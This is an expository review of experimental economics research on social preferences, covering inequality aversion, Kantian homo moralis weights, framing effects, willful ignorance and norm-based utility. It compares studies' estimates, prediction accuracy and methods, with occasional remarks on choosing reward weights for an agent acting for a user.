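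If people typically differ from their type's average beta by 0.10, using the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.10², or 0.010. Using each person's own estimate gives 0.18², or 0.032, more than three times as large. The best prediction puts about three quarters of the weight on the type's average and one quarter on the individual estimate, and its mean squared error is 0.008. This would explain why adding individual estimates to the types helped a little in both kinds of game.

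If errors shrink in the usual way as choices accumulate, a person would need to make about 250 choices rather than 78 before their own estimate was as accurate as their type's average. A designer whose agent acts for one user would therefore do better to start from the average for that user's type and move towards the user's own estimates as the user makes more choices.

### The same test with the Swiss public

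Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, repeated the comparison with 1,731 adults broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Some took part in 2017, some in 2020, and 467 in both years. Each participant chose one of seven divisions in each of 12 tasks. The middle option was always an equal split. In some tasks participants could pay to raise the other person's payoff, and in others they could pay to lower it.

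Fehr and colleagues grouped people without assuming a utility function. Their algorithm treats a person's 12 choices as a point in a 12-dimensional space and starts with everyone in one cluster. It opens a new cluster when someone is too far from every existing centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until nobody changes cluster. The researchers set the maximum distance, which determines the number of clusters.

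Going from one cluster to two and then three brought people much closer to the centres of their clusters, but adding more made little difference. In two of the four data sets the fourth cluster contained one person, in another it contained nine, and in the last it just split the inequality-averse group in two. With only two clusters, the algorithm grouped selfish people with inequality-averse people in one data set and with altruists in another.

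Fehr and colleagues then estimated an alpha and a beta for a representative agent, for each type and for each person. They used these estimates to predict choices in new tasks that did not offer an equal split. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Data set | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Selfish | Correct: one agent | Correct: three types | Correct: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
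| **Both years, 2017 choices** | 48% | 42% | 10% | 65.3% | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| **Both years, 2020 choices** | 45% | 39% | 16% | 49.0% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| **2017 only** | 54% | 30% | 17% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| **2020 only** | 46% | 30% | 24% | 51.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |

The three-type model beat the representative-agent model by 7 to 18 percentage points and roughly tied with the individual estimates. The tie is more impressive than the one in Bruhin's study, because the statistical method had already reduced the noise in each person's estimates by pulling them towards the population average. But the test was easier in another way, since both sets of tasks asked people to divide money with a passive stranger.

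Gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning algorithm, matched at least 97% of the choices they had trained on but only 28% to 33% of the new ones. All the training tasks had an equal split in the middle, so the algorithm had no examples of what someone who wants equality does when no equal split is available. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can predict choices in that case too, because it assigns a value to every split, equal or not.

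### Students and everyone else

Bruhin and colleagues found no inequality-averse type among their students, although it is the largest group in the Swiss public. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared 65 students from the same two universities with 815 adults surveyed in 2017, using the same 12 tasks for both. Among the adults, 51% were inequality averse, 34% altruistic and 15% selfish. Among the students, 55% were selfish and 41% altruistic, with no inequality-averse cluster. Only one student most often chose the equal split both when it helped the other person and when it hurt them, whereas 20 to 30 would be expected to if students were like the public.

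Age seems to explain much of the difference. Among the 815 adults, being 50 years older went with an alpha about 0.75 higher and a beta about 0.7 higher, on average, after adjusting for income, education and gender. We can't tell from a single survey whether people change as they age or whether generations differ. University graduates had an alpha about 0.45 lower than people with only compulsory schooling, while income made no clear difference. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, students had an alpha about 0.6 lower than non-students of the same age and gender.

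Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest had found a similar pattern in 2008, in a representative Dutch sample that played ultimatum and dictator games. According to Fehr and Charness, they estimated a curved version of the Fehr-Schmidt model and found that young, educated people minded being behind much less than others did. They also found a lot of inequality aversion, but Bruhin and colleagues point out that the 2008 model did not allow for altruism or pure selfishness. The Dutch study is therefore better evidence of how groups differ than of how many people belong to each type.

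The evidence is against another possible explanation, that unusually selfish students sign up for experiments. *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences* reports that students who were more generous in an unrelated donation drive were neither more nor less likely to take part. In *The Missing Type* (2024), another version of their study, Epper, Senn and Fehr cite further work with the same conclusion. The first paper also found that students and the public behaved very similarly in a trust game. That does not contradict the Swiss results, because returning trust does not require a willingness to take money from someone who has more, so a trust game could miss the difference between students and the public.

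### Why the counts disagree

Fehr and Charness collected results from studies that used the same test as Hedegaard and colleagues' Danish experiment.

| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five student samples** | 7% to 12% | 28% to 50% | 2% to 10% | 29% to 58% |
| **Danish public** | 23% | 47% | 9% | 20% |
| **US public** | 42% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
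| **German public, 2016** | 65% | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| **German public, 2018** | 68% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

The low share of inequality-averse students is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Bruhin and colleagues acknowledge that never offering an equal split may have hidden some inequality aversion. But this test includes an equal split in every choice and still classifies at most 12% of students as inequality averse. The gap between Denmark and Germany is as large as many of the gaps between students and the public, and neither the test nor student samples can explain it. It may reflect differences between the countries or in how researchers recruited people.

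The disagreement about selfish people has more to do with method. Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type, although simulations showed that their model would have detected one. Their design included very cheap ways to help, and moderate altruists were willing to pay 15 cents to give someone else a dollar. If helping had always cost more, the same people would have looked selfish. If the "selfish" students in the later Swiss study were mostly people of this kind, then in both samples about half give only when it is cheap and about 40% give generously.

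The same choices can be labelled very differently depending on how people are classified. In Rudolf Kerschbamer's sample of 92 Austrian students, one of the five in the table, 49% behaved consistently with selfishness under his own classification. When Bruhin and colleagues translated the same data into their types, about 30% were moderately altruistic, 32% strongly altruistic and 5% behindness averse. Clustering also changes the counts, because it merges small groups, such as the spiteful, into larger ones. One Danish study that used clustering classed 33% of people as predominantly selfish, compared with 20% in the table.

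The types also depend on which motives the formula contains. For example, van Leeuwen and Alger add a weight for Kantian morality. A designer who borrows a type should therefore take its estimated weights and the range of prices used to estimate them, rather than its name. Whose weights a reward should use is a separate question, but weights from student experiments leave out most of the people who would pay to reduce the payoff of someone who has more than they do.

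## Adding a Kantian term: van Leeuwen and Alger

The formulas so far score what each player receives and, in some cases, how the players have treated one another. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described a different kind of motive. A person with *homo moralis* preferences, as they called them, also cares about what they would earn if the other player acted the same way:

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

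Here x is the person's own strategy and y is the strategy they expect from the other player. The first payoff, π(x, y), is what the person expects to earn, and the second, π(x, x), is what they would earn if the other player also used x. The Kantian weight, kappa (κ), runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for someone who cares only about the second payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, someone who expects the other player to defect gets 1 point by defecting. Cooperating earns nothing, but it would earn 3 points if the other player did the same, so it scores 3κ. They therefore cooperate if κ is above one third, and the threshold is the same for someone who expects cooperation. Both players value the hypothetical payoff in itself, without believing that their cooperation will make the other player cooperate.

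*A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2025) summarises the evolutionary case for this motive. Among all continuous preferences, only homo moralis is evolutionarily stable in every game that Alger and Weibull's model covers, provided that players cannot observe each other's preferences and that similar people meet more often than by chance. Suppose a rare type meets its own kind a quarter of the time. If its members play x and everyone else plays y, they earn 0.75 × π(x, y) + 0.25 × π(x, x) on average, which is what a person with a κ of 0.25 maximises. Once everyone plays the strategy such a person would choose, a rare type cannot earn more by playing anything else. This is a reason to look for the motive in people, but it does not show how strong the motive is in any particular group.

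To measure it, van Leeuwen and Alger combined the Kantian term with the two Fehr-Schmidt terms:

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) − α × behind(x, y) − β × ahead(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The terms "behind" and "ahead" are the average amounts by which the person expects to trail or lead the other player. All three parameters can have any sign. Setting κ to zero gives the Fehr-Schmidt formula without its restrictions, and setting α and β to zero gives homo moralis. Lu and colleagues later fitted the same function to GPT-4o.

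### Why dictator games cannot reveal the motive

Suppose two people each have an equal chance of being the dictator, and the experimenter multiplies every euro given by m. An altruist who puts weight β on the other person's money gives if

m > (1 − β) / β

A Kantian thinks about the rule "give a euro when you are the dictator". Following it costs them a euro in one role. If the other person followed it too, they would receive m euros in the other role. They give if κ × m is above 1, or

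m > 1 / κ

An altruist with a β of 0.2 and a Kantian with a κ of 0.25 both give everything when the multiplier is above 4 and nothing when it is below. Every κ has a matching β, so no set of multipliers can distinguish the two motives. An estimate of altruism from a dictator game may therefore include a Kantian motive, at least if people know they could have had either role.

### How the Tilburg games separate them

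In each of the 18 games, the 136 Tilburg participants chose a move for every position they might face, knowing they were equally likely to move first or second. They also guessed what percentage of the others would make each choice. They earned money for their choices in one randomly drawn game and for the accuracy of their guesses in another, so they had little reason to use either as a hedge against the other.

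Two of the trust games show how this helps. The first mover can end the game with 30 points for each player, or invest. If the first mover invests, the second mover can keep 90 and leave the first mover 10, or return the trust, which gives both players 50 in one game and 70 in the other. If κ is zero, a first mover who is certain that the second mover will keep the 90 makes the same choice in both games, whatever their α and β, because they do not expect either player to get the 50 or the 70.

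A Kantian may choose differently. Suppose a player has a κ of 0.25 and would return trust as a second mover. They would lose 20 points by investing, which counts as 15 after multiplying by 1 − κ. If both players invested and returned trust, this player would gain 20 points in each role in the first game and 40 in each role in the second. Those gains total 40 and 80 points, which count as 10 and 20 after multiplying by κ. Only the second game's gain exceeds the loss of 15, so they invest only in that game.

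Participants invested more often in the second game, 46% of the time compared with 18%. But they also expected more second movers to return trust, 31% compared with 19%, and a selfish person might invest for that reason alone. Without participants' guesses about second movers, an analyst could attribute investment to morality when it was due to optimism.

### Two versions, different types

The estimates differ between versions of the study. In the July 2021 draft, the main estimates for types assume logarithmic utility of money, so each doubling of a payoff is equally valuable. The main estimates in the November 2023 revision assume linear utility, so each extra point is equally valuable. Van Leeuwen and Alger describe the types the same way in the article published in 2024, which replaced that revision.

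Both versions exclude participants with any of the three parameters estimated above 2 or below −2, leaving 109 of the 136 participants in the draft and 112 in the revision. The estimates below come from models with one, two or three types.

| Version | Share | Alpha | Beta | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021 draft, one type** | 100% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| **2021 draft, two types** | 62% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
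| | 38% | 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| **2021 draft, three types** | 33% | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| | 30% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| | 37% | 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| **2023 revision, one type** | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| **2023 revision, two types** | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **2023 revision, three types** | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
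| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Kappa is positive for every type in both versions and varies little between types. The estimates of the other parameters differ between the versions. According to the draft, more than a third of participants are spiteful, meaning they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. In the revision, the corresponding group dislikes being behind but doesn't care about being ahead.

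In the draft, van Leeuwen and Alger also estimate the two-type model with linear utility, and 102 of the 109 participants stay in the corresponding group. Members of the smaller group chose to defect in every position in 87% of their prisoner's dilemmas, and in 85% of their trust games they chose neither to invest nor to return trust. Whether the formula represents this behaviour as spite depends on the assumption about how utility varies with money.

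Although κ is positive for every type, some participants may not be Kantian. In the draft, the best individual formula by BIC included κ for 34 of the 109 participants and was pure self-interest for 37. Some of those 37 may have a small κ, because a weak motive is hard to detect with only 18 games per person. When the revision also allowed for reciprocity, the best formula included κ for 21 of 112 participants and β for 77.

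### How risk aversion passes for guilt

In one of the ultimatum games, the proposer can choose 50 points for each player, or offer a division that gives the proposer 85 and the responder 15. If the responder rejects the unequal division, both get 10. Participants expected 72% of responders to accept it. A selfish proposer with linear utility expects

0.72 × 85 + 0.28 × 10 = 64

points from the unequal offer and makes it. With logarithmic utility, the same gamble is worth only about 47 points for certain, so an equally selfish proposer takes the 50. In the experiment, 60% of participants chose the equal split.

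An analyst who assumes linear utility can't use caution to explain why the proposer gives up 14 points on average, but could explain it with aheadness aversion. The proposer would be 70 points ahead 72% of the time, so a β of 14 / (0.72 × 70), or 0.28, is enough to explain the equal split. The analyst would then mistake a selfish proposer's caution for guilt about being ahead.

Logarithmic utility lowers β even when there is no risk. In the second trust game above, returning trust means taking 70 points instead of 90 and avoiding a lead of 80. If κ is zero, that choice requires a β above 0.25 with linear utility but only above 0.11 with logarithmic utility, because the logarithm shrinks the step from 70 to 90 relative to the gap between 10 and 90.

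The draft's estimates for a representative agent show how much such assumptions matter. All four rows describe the same 109 people.

| Assumptions | Alpha | Beta | Kappa | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear utility, people's own guesses** | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −2,426.8 |
| **Logarithmic utility, people's own guesses** | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −2,336.9 |
| **Logarithmic utility, correct expectations** | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.36 | −2,462.0 |
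| **Logarithmic utility, own guesses, no Kantian term** | −0.03 | 0.15 | | −2,425.2 |

The estimate of β falls from 0.25 to zero when utility is logarithmic, and to −0.28 if the analyst also replaces people's guesses with the actual frequencies. Leaving out κ raises β from zero to 0.15 and makes the average person seem indifferent to being behind. A designer therefore cannot take α and β from a study without a Kantian term and add κ from van Leeuwen and Alger.

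The logarithmic model fits better, and 83% of participants made cautious choices in a separate lottery task. Both results count against the β of 0.25, but they do not establish that the true value is zero. In the revision, van Leeuwen and Alger warn that loss aversion or mental accounting could produce the same caution over small sums, and they did not design the experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

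Copying the parameters without the utility curve can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and expects the other player to cooperate, so that cooperating scores 3. With the linear estimates in the table's first row, defecting scores

0.90 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.7

and the agent cooperates. With the estimates from the second row, defecting scores

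0.79 × 4 − 0.00 × 4 + 0.21 × 1 = 3.37

and the agent defects. The second calculation is wrong because those estimates belong with logarithms, but the designer cannot simply take logarithms of the points. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

### What the Kantian term adds to prediction

Both versions include the test in which each person's parameters, estimated from 17 games, predict their plan in the remaining one.

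| Formula | 2021 draft | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| **Self-interest** | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| **Alpha and beta** | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| **Alpha, beta and reciprocity** | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| **Alpha, beta and kappa** | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| **All of these terms** | | 58.8% |

In the draft, adding κ to α and β raised correct predictions from 9.6 to 10.1 out of 18 games per person. This gain is about half the improvement that α and β bring over self-interest, and van Leeuwen and Alger give no margin of error for it. The gain was larger when two types replaced individual estimates, with accuracy rising from 50.2% to 54.8%, so κ may be most useful to someone who knows a person's type but little else about them.

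Adding κ to the representative-agent model improved its fit only slightly. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the plan a person actually chose rose from 29% to 30%. The log-likelihood rose by 88 points, far more than enough to justify one parameter, because even a very small improvement per plan adds up over 1,962 plans.

In the revision, the gain in individual predictions nearly disappeared. Adding κ to α and β increased accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction for every 19 people. Adding κ to a formula that already included reciprocity reduced accuracy by the same amount. Van Leeuwen and Alger conclude that κ and reciprocity both add little to out-of-sample prediction. The utility of money seems to matter here too. When they allowed for risk aversion, formulas with κ again predicted substantially better than the others in the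 one-type and two-type models.

The formula with reciprocity predicted best in the revision, but its estimates are odd. In the two-type model, 42% of participants have a β of 0.17 that falls by 0.27, to −0.10, after a kind move. Taken literally, the negative value means that these people like being ahead of someone who has just been kind to them.

The design of the games is a likelier explanation. In nearly all of them, a second mover can earn more than the first mover only after a kind move, by exploiting cooperation or trust. A first mover earns more mainly through an unequal ultimatum offer, which is risky and does not respond to an earlier move. The reciprocity term therefore lets β differ between risky offers and safe choices. If risk aversion inflates β for the offers, a negative reciprocity term can correct it for the safe choices. This would explain why the odd signs largely disappeared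 when van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for risk aversion. It also means that part of the gain from the reciprocity term may have nothing to do with returning kindness.

The case for including κ is therefore weak for a designer who wants to imitate people, and it depends on the utility curve. A designer might still include κ because they think an agent ought to follow rules it would want others to follow. That is a moral argument, so it doesn't depend on whether κ makes predictions of Tilburg students' choices a percentage point more or less accurate.

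### Six formulas and one dilemma

An earlier experiment compared homo moralis with rival models instead of combining them. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) analysed the choices of 96 students in Zurich who had each played a single game. Each player got 30 units if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 5. As in Tilburg, participants made choices for both roles before a random draw assigned them one, and they also guessed how others would respond.

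Miettinen and colleagues sorted participants into eight groups by their three choices and gave each formula its own parameters in each group. The hit rate is the share of people whose choices were optimal under the formula, given their own guesses. A formula that permits almost anything will have a high hit rate, so they also calculated a score that subtracts from the hit rate the share of possible guesses with which the formula would have been consistent. For this score they used four groups, based only on participants' replies as second mover. Finally, they fitted each formula with a logit rule.

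| Formula | Parameters | Hit rate | Score | BIC, one group | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 0 | 28% | 0.16 | 393 | 316 |
| **Altruism** | 1 | 44% | 0.02 | 398 | 323 |
| **Homo moralis** | 1 | 83% | 0.33 | 398 | 289 |
| **Inequality aversion** | 2 | 60% | 0.28 | 361 | 263 |
| **Charness-Rabin without reciprocity** | 2 | 82% | 0.26 | 371 | 208 |
| **Charness-Rabin with reciprocity** | 3 | 83% | 0.26 | 377 | 218 |

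Homo moralis ties for the best hit rate and has the best score. Inequality aversion has the best (lowest) BIC with one group, and Charness and Rabin's formula without reciprocity has the best with four. With one group, the estimated κ is zero, which Miettinen and colleagues attribute to the roughly 85% of participants who answered defection with defection. They also note that one simple dilemma can do little to distinguish the formulas.

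These figures all measure in-sample fit. The groups are built from the same choices that the formulas are then used to explain, which favours any formula flexible enough to fit each group separately. Some of the differences in fit also come from restrictions on parameters rather than from motives. Inequality aversion and the Charness-Rabin formula without reciprocity differ only in their restrictions. Without those restrictions they are the same formula, which fits 95% of participants.

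The hit rate for homo moralis also depends on very large Kantian weights. A second mover who returns cooperation gives up 20 units. If both players did so, their combined payoff would be 60 instead of 55, a gain of only 5 across the two roles. A Kantian who cooperates as first mover therefore returns cooperation if

κ × 5 ≥ (1 − κ) × 20

which requires a κ of at least 0.8. Half of the 80 people whom homo moralis fits need a weight that high, whereas van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates for types range from 0.09 to 0.23. Their formula can use β to explain why someone returns cooperation, so κ has less to explain. A κ from a formula without α and β is not comparable with theirs, even though it has the same name.

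Participants' guesses about others also explain much of the behavior in Zurich. Of those who returned cooperation but not defection, 92% also cooperated as first movers, compared with 29% of those who always defected as second movers. The first group expected 67% of others to return cooperation and 12% to cooperate after a defection, while the second group expected 35% and 21%. With the first pair of guesses, a purely selfish first mover expects 21.75 units from cooperating and 14.8 from defecting. With the second pair, the figures are 13.75 and 18.4. Each group's average guesses would therefore have led even a selfish person to the opening move that most of the group made, so the gap in first moves need not reflect a difference in principle.

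### What counts as the same strategy

The other formulas in these comparisons require only the players' payoffs and a record of their moves, but the Kantian term also requires a definition of what counts as doing the same thing. Van Leeuwen and Alger supplied one by giving each player an equal chance of either role, so that a strategy specifies what to do in both. Outside such experiments, players often have different roles and options.

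Salonia uses a small game to show that the definition can determine the choice. Each of two players picks left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both pick left, or if one picks middle and the other right, and otherwise both get nothing. Left is the only option that pays when both players pick it. Someone with a κ above one half will therefore pick left even if they are certain that the other player won't and that they will earn nothing. If the names "middle" and "right" are swapped for one player, every option pays when both players pick the same name. The Kantian reason for preferring left is then gone, even though each combination of moves pays the same as before.

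Salonia's alternative counts two players as doing the same thing when they make equal sacrifices, measured by how far each falls short of their own aims, so it does not depend on names. A designer who wants a Kantian reward for an agent, such as one negotiating with a seller on a buyer's behalf, would have to choose between such definitions before κ had any meaning.

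## When the same payoffs produce different choices: options, wording and excuses

A formula that scores only final payoffs must rank options the same way whenever the payoffs are the same, even if the options are renamed. Renaming them can, however, change what a Kantian formula recommends. In several experiments, people chose differently when researchers changed the wording, the source of the money or the list of options. Reciprocity explains little of this, because in most of these experiments the other person had done nothing that called for reward or punishment.

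### Adding an option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired University of Maryland students and gave each student $5, plus another $5 to the dictator. In the baseline, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. Other groups could also take money from the recipient, and one of those groups had first earned its money by sorting mail for half an hour.

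| Dictator's options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give up to $5** | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| **Give up to $5 or take $1** | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| **Give or take up to $5** | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| **Give or take up to $5, earned money** | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Under the Fehr-Schmidt, Bolton-Ockenfels and CES formulas, a dictator's score rises to a single peak and then falls as the gift grows. Someone whose best choice was to give $2 would still prefer that to taking $1, so only people who would otherwise have given nothing should take. About 71% of the second group should therefore have given something, as in the first.

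Noisy choices can explain part of the drop in giving. List's averages imply that about a fifth of the second group took the dollar. Under the logit rule, a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion, so the share of givers would fall from 71% to about 56%. It actually fell to 35%. The baseline had only 24 dictators, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference was statistically significant. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

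List's explanation is that giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the baseline but looks moderate once taking is possible. He does not conclude that people are simply selfish. At least half of those who could take $5 left the recipient something, and when both players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took.

### Whose money is it?

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) studied earned money more closely. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each to invest in two games with different partners. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each student then proposed how to divide the pair's total output.

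The model gives each person a fair amount m that depends on how the pair produced the money:

V = c × y − f × (y − m)² / (2X)

Here y is what the person keeps, X is the total, c is the weight on money and f is the weight on fairness. The best choice is to keep m + (c / f) × X, or everything if that exceeds the total. Suppose you invest 200 kroner at the high rate and produce 800, while your partner invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. Three ideals give three values of m:

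| Ideal | Fair amount | Your fair amount | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | Half the total | 500 | 43.5% |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | In proportion to investment | 667 | 38.1% |
| **Libertarian** | What each person produced | 800 | 18.4% |

Dropping any one of the ideals lowers the log-likelihood by at least 13 points, though the estimated shares have standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Only strict egalitarians judge fairness by final payoffs alone. For the other 56%, whether a split of 500 each is fair depends on who invested what.

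The average offer cannot show any of this, because under every ideal the two partners' fair offers add up to the total. The students also differed in how much they cared about fairness. The median student would keep what they considered fair plus about 13% of the total, while about 35% of students cared so little about fairness that they would most likely offer nothing.

With several ideals available, people could pick whichever one favours them. Doing so would have justified keeping 59.3% on average when the partners differed in investment or rate of return, compared with 50% when they were identical. Students proposed to keep 73% when the partners differed and 71% when they were identical, and the difference was not significant.

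An earlier experiment by James Konow found more self-serving judgment. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes how dictators and recipients prepared the same number of letters, but dictators received an arbitrarily higher credit for each. After dividing their own pair's money, dictators divided money between two strangers in the same positions. Among those whose choices were consistent with the theory, 39% favoured the stranger with the higher credit, whereas people who had not first divided their own pair's money split the strangers' money equally. A designer who infers a fairness ideal from people with a stake in the outcome may therefore copy their excuse for favouring themselves.

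### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let people avoid finding out what their choice would do to someone else. Dictators chose between A and B, with these payoffs in dollars (the dictator's come first):

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| **B** | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted, 74% chose B. Another group knew only that the two cases were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one applied. In that group, 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

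Under the weighted formula from the first section, someone with a w above 0.2 picks B when interests conflict and A when they agree. Such a person benefits from knowing whether interests conflict, so at most the 26% who would pick A anyway should choose not to press the button. Spiekermann argues that the experiment rules out any theory in which people care only about the distribution of payoffs.

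The finding has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, avoided the information. The rate ranged from 16% to 73%. A comment by Larson and Capra (2009), also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original results under double-blind conditions, so the effect does not depend on an experimenter being able to tell who chose what.

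Why people avoid the information is less certain. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the game with a control condition in which the decision-maker's payoff went to a third person. These decision-makers had no selfishness to hide, yet many still skipped the information. Across studies with 4,626 participants, concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion and a reluctance to trade one person off against another.

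That weakens Spiekermann's argument, because a payoff formula can produce the same behaviour if looking takes even a little effort. By the weighted formula, the information is worth (5w − 1) / 2 points, which is 0.25 for someone with a w of 0.3. If clicking and reading is more trouble than that, they will not look. If they don't know which case applies, A is the better choice for anyone with a w below 1, since B costs them a dollar and the other person gets $3 on average either way. The 86% who chose A uninformed are therefore weak evidence of selfishness.

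The fixed effort of looking cannot fully explain why people avoid information, though. Grossman and Hua report that avoidance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and further when the information appeared by default. Effort could explain that. But they also report that people readily chose to look, even when ignorance was the default, if ignorance no longer served as an excuse. This suggests that some of them avoid information strategically.

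### A moral cost

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, proposed a formula that makes room for such influences:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money from action a when the stakes are v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on the stakes, the strength of the social norm against it (n) and how closely others are watching (s). The moral cost is higher when the action does more harm, breaks a stronger norm or attracts more scrutiny. Levitt and List use the formula to argue that laboratory experiments exaggerate generosity, because participants know that a researcher is recording what they do.

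The formula can describe the taking games. If taking carries a fixed moral penalty, people take when the gain is larger than the penalty. This fits List's results, where nearly twice as many participants took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. But the formula can explain why giving also fell only if the norm changes with the available options. That is plausible, but List had no separate measure of the norm, and Levitt and List do not specify a shape for M, so an analyst can always say after the fact that the norm must have been weaker.

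The formula's prediction about stakes is also loose. Levitt and List expect money to matter more relative to fairness as stakes rise, but allow for exceptions. Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which people still gave up money to help or hurt others at stakes of up to $10,000. Levitt and List's prediction is compatible with both this result and the opposite one.

### Measuring the norm first

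*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) addressed this weakness by measuring the norm separately. It compared two versions of a dictator game that offer the same final payoffs, every whole-dollar split of $10. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the taking version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5.

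The researchers asked 199 people who were not playing to rate how socially appropriate each action was. Each person rated the actions in one of the two versions on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). They earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if a randomly drawn rating matched the most common answer in their session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion, and the researchers treated this shared expectation as the norm.

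Raters scored the same unequal split lower when it came from taking money than when it came from giving it. Leaving the other person with $2 scored −0.44 on average when it meant giving $2 and −0.67 when it meant taking $3. Leaving them with $4 averaged 0.14 when it meant giving $4 and −0.09 when it meant taking $1. An equal split scored about 0.9 whether or not taking was possible.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a study also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings. This is reassuring because dictators might have rated selfish choices more leniently.

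Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play one of the two versions for real money, and fitted this formula with a logit rule:

U = p × own payoff + g × N(a)

N(a) is the average rating of action a, p is the weight on each dollar and g is the weight on appropriateness. The estimates were 0.656 for p and 1.858 for g. Moving from the worst possible rating to the best is therefore worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or $5.66. The table compares the students' choices with the shares calculated from these two weights and the ratings.

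| Left the other person with | Standard: actual | Standard: formula | Taking: actual | Taking: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| **$1 to $4** | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| **$5** | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| **More than $5** | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

A formula based on payoffs alone would predict the same distribution in both versions. With the norm term, the formula correctly predicts more equal splits and fewer small gifts in the taking version. But it predicts a rise in equal splits of only 7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 18. The shortfall could be due to chance, since each version had only about 50 dictators. Even so, Krupka and Weber's conclusion that norms explain almost all of the change is stronger than these figures support.

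They also reanalysed an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber in which dictators could decline to play. Those who declined kept $10, and the other person never learned that there had been a game. Declining paid both people the same as playing and giving nothing, but raters scored declining at −0.07 and giving nothing at −0.80. Average sharing fell by about half when dictators could decline.

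Krupka and Weber argue that people will pay a fairly constant amount to behave appropriately. The estimate from the Lazear data, $5.68, nearly matches their own. But the estimate from List's baseline and $1 taking game is only $2.67, so a designer should not assume the amount is always about $5.

### Scoring the description

In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2024), Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc argue that economists should define utility on the words that describe an action. In such a model, two actions with the same payoffs can have different utilities if their descriptions differ.

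Some of their evidence comes from games in which only the words change. Capraro and Andrea Vanzo had dictators decide who would get 50 cents and who nothing, and described the actions with one of six terms, ranging from stealing to donating. The wording changed how often people gave up the money, and moral judgments of the words helped explain the differences. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that ultimatum responders were less willing to "reduce the proposer's payoff" than to "reject the offer", although either choice leaves both players with nothing.

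In an experiment by Capraro and David Rand, participants chose between an equal division and one with a higher total payoff, and the researchers varied which option they labelled as morally right. People who chose the labelled option, whichever it was, gave more in a dictator game and cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma. If generous people follow the label, a parameter that seems to measure a taste for equality may partly measure a wish to do whatever the instructions present as right.

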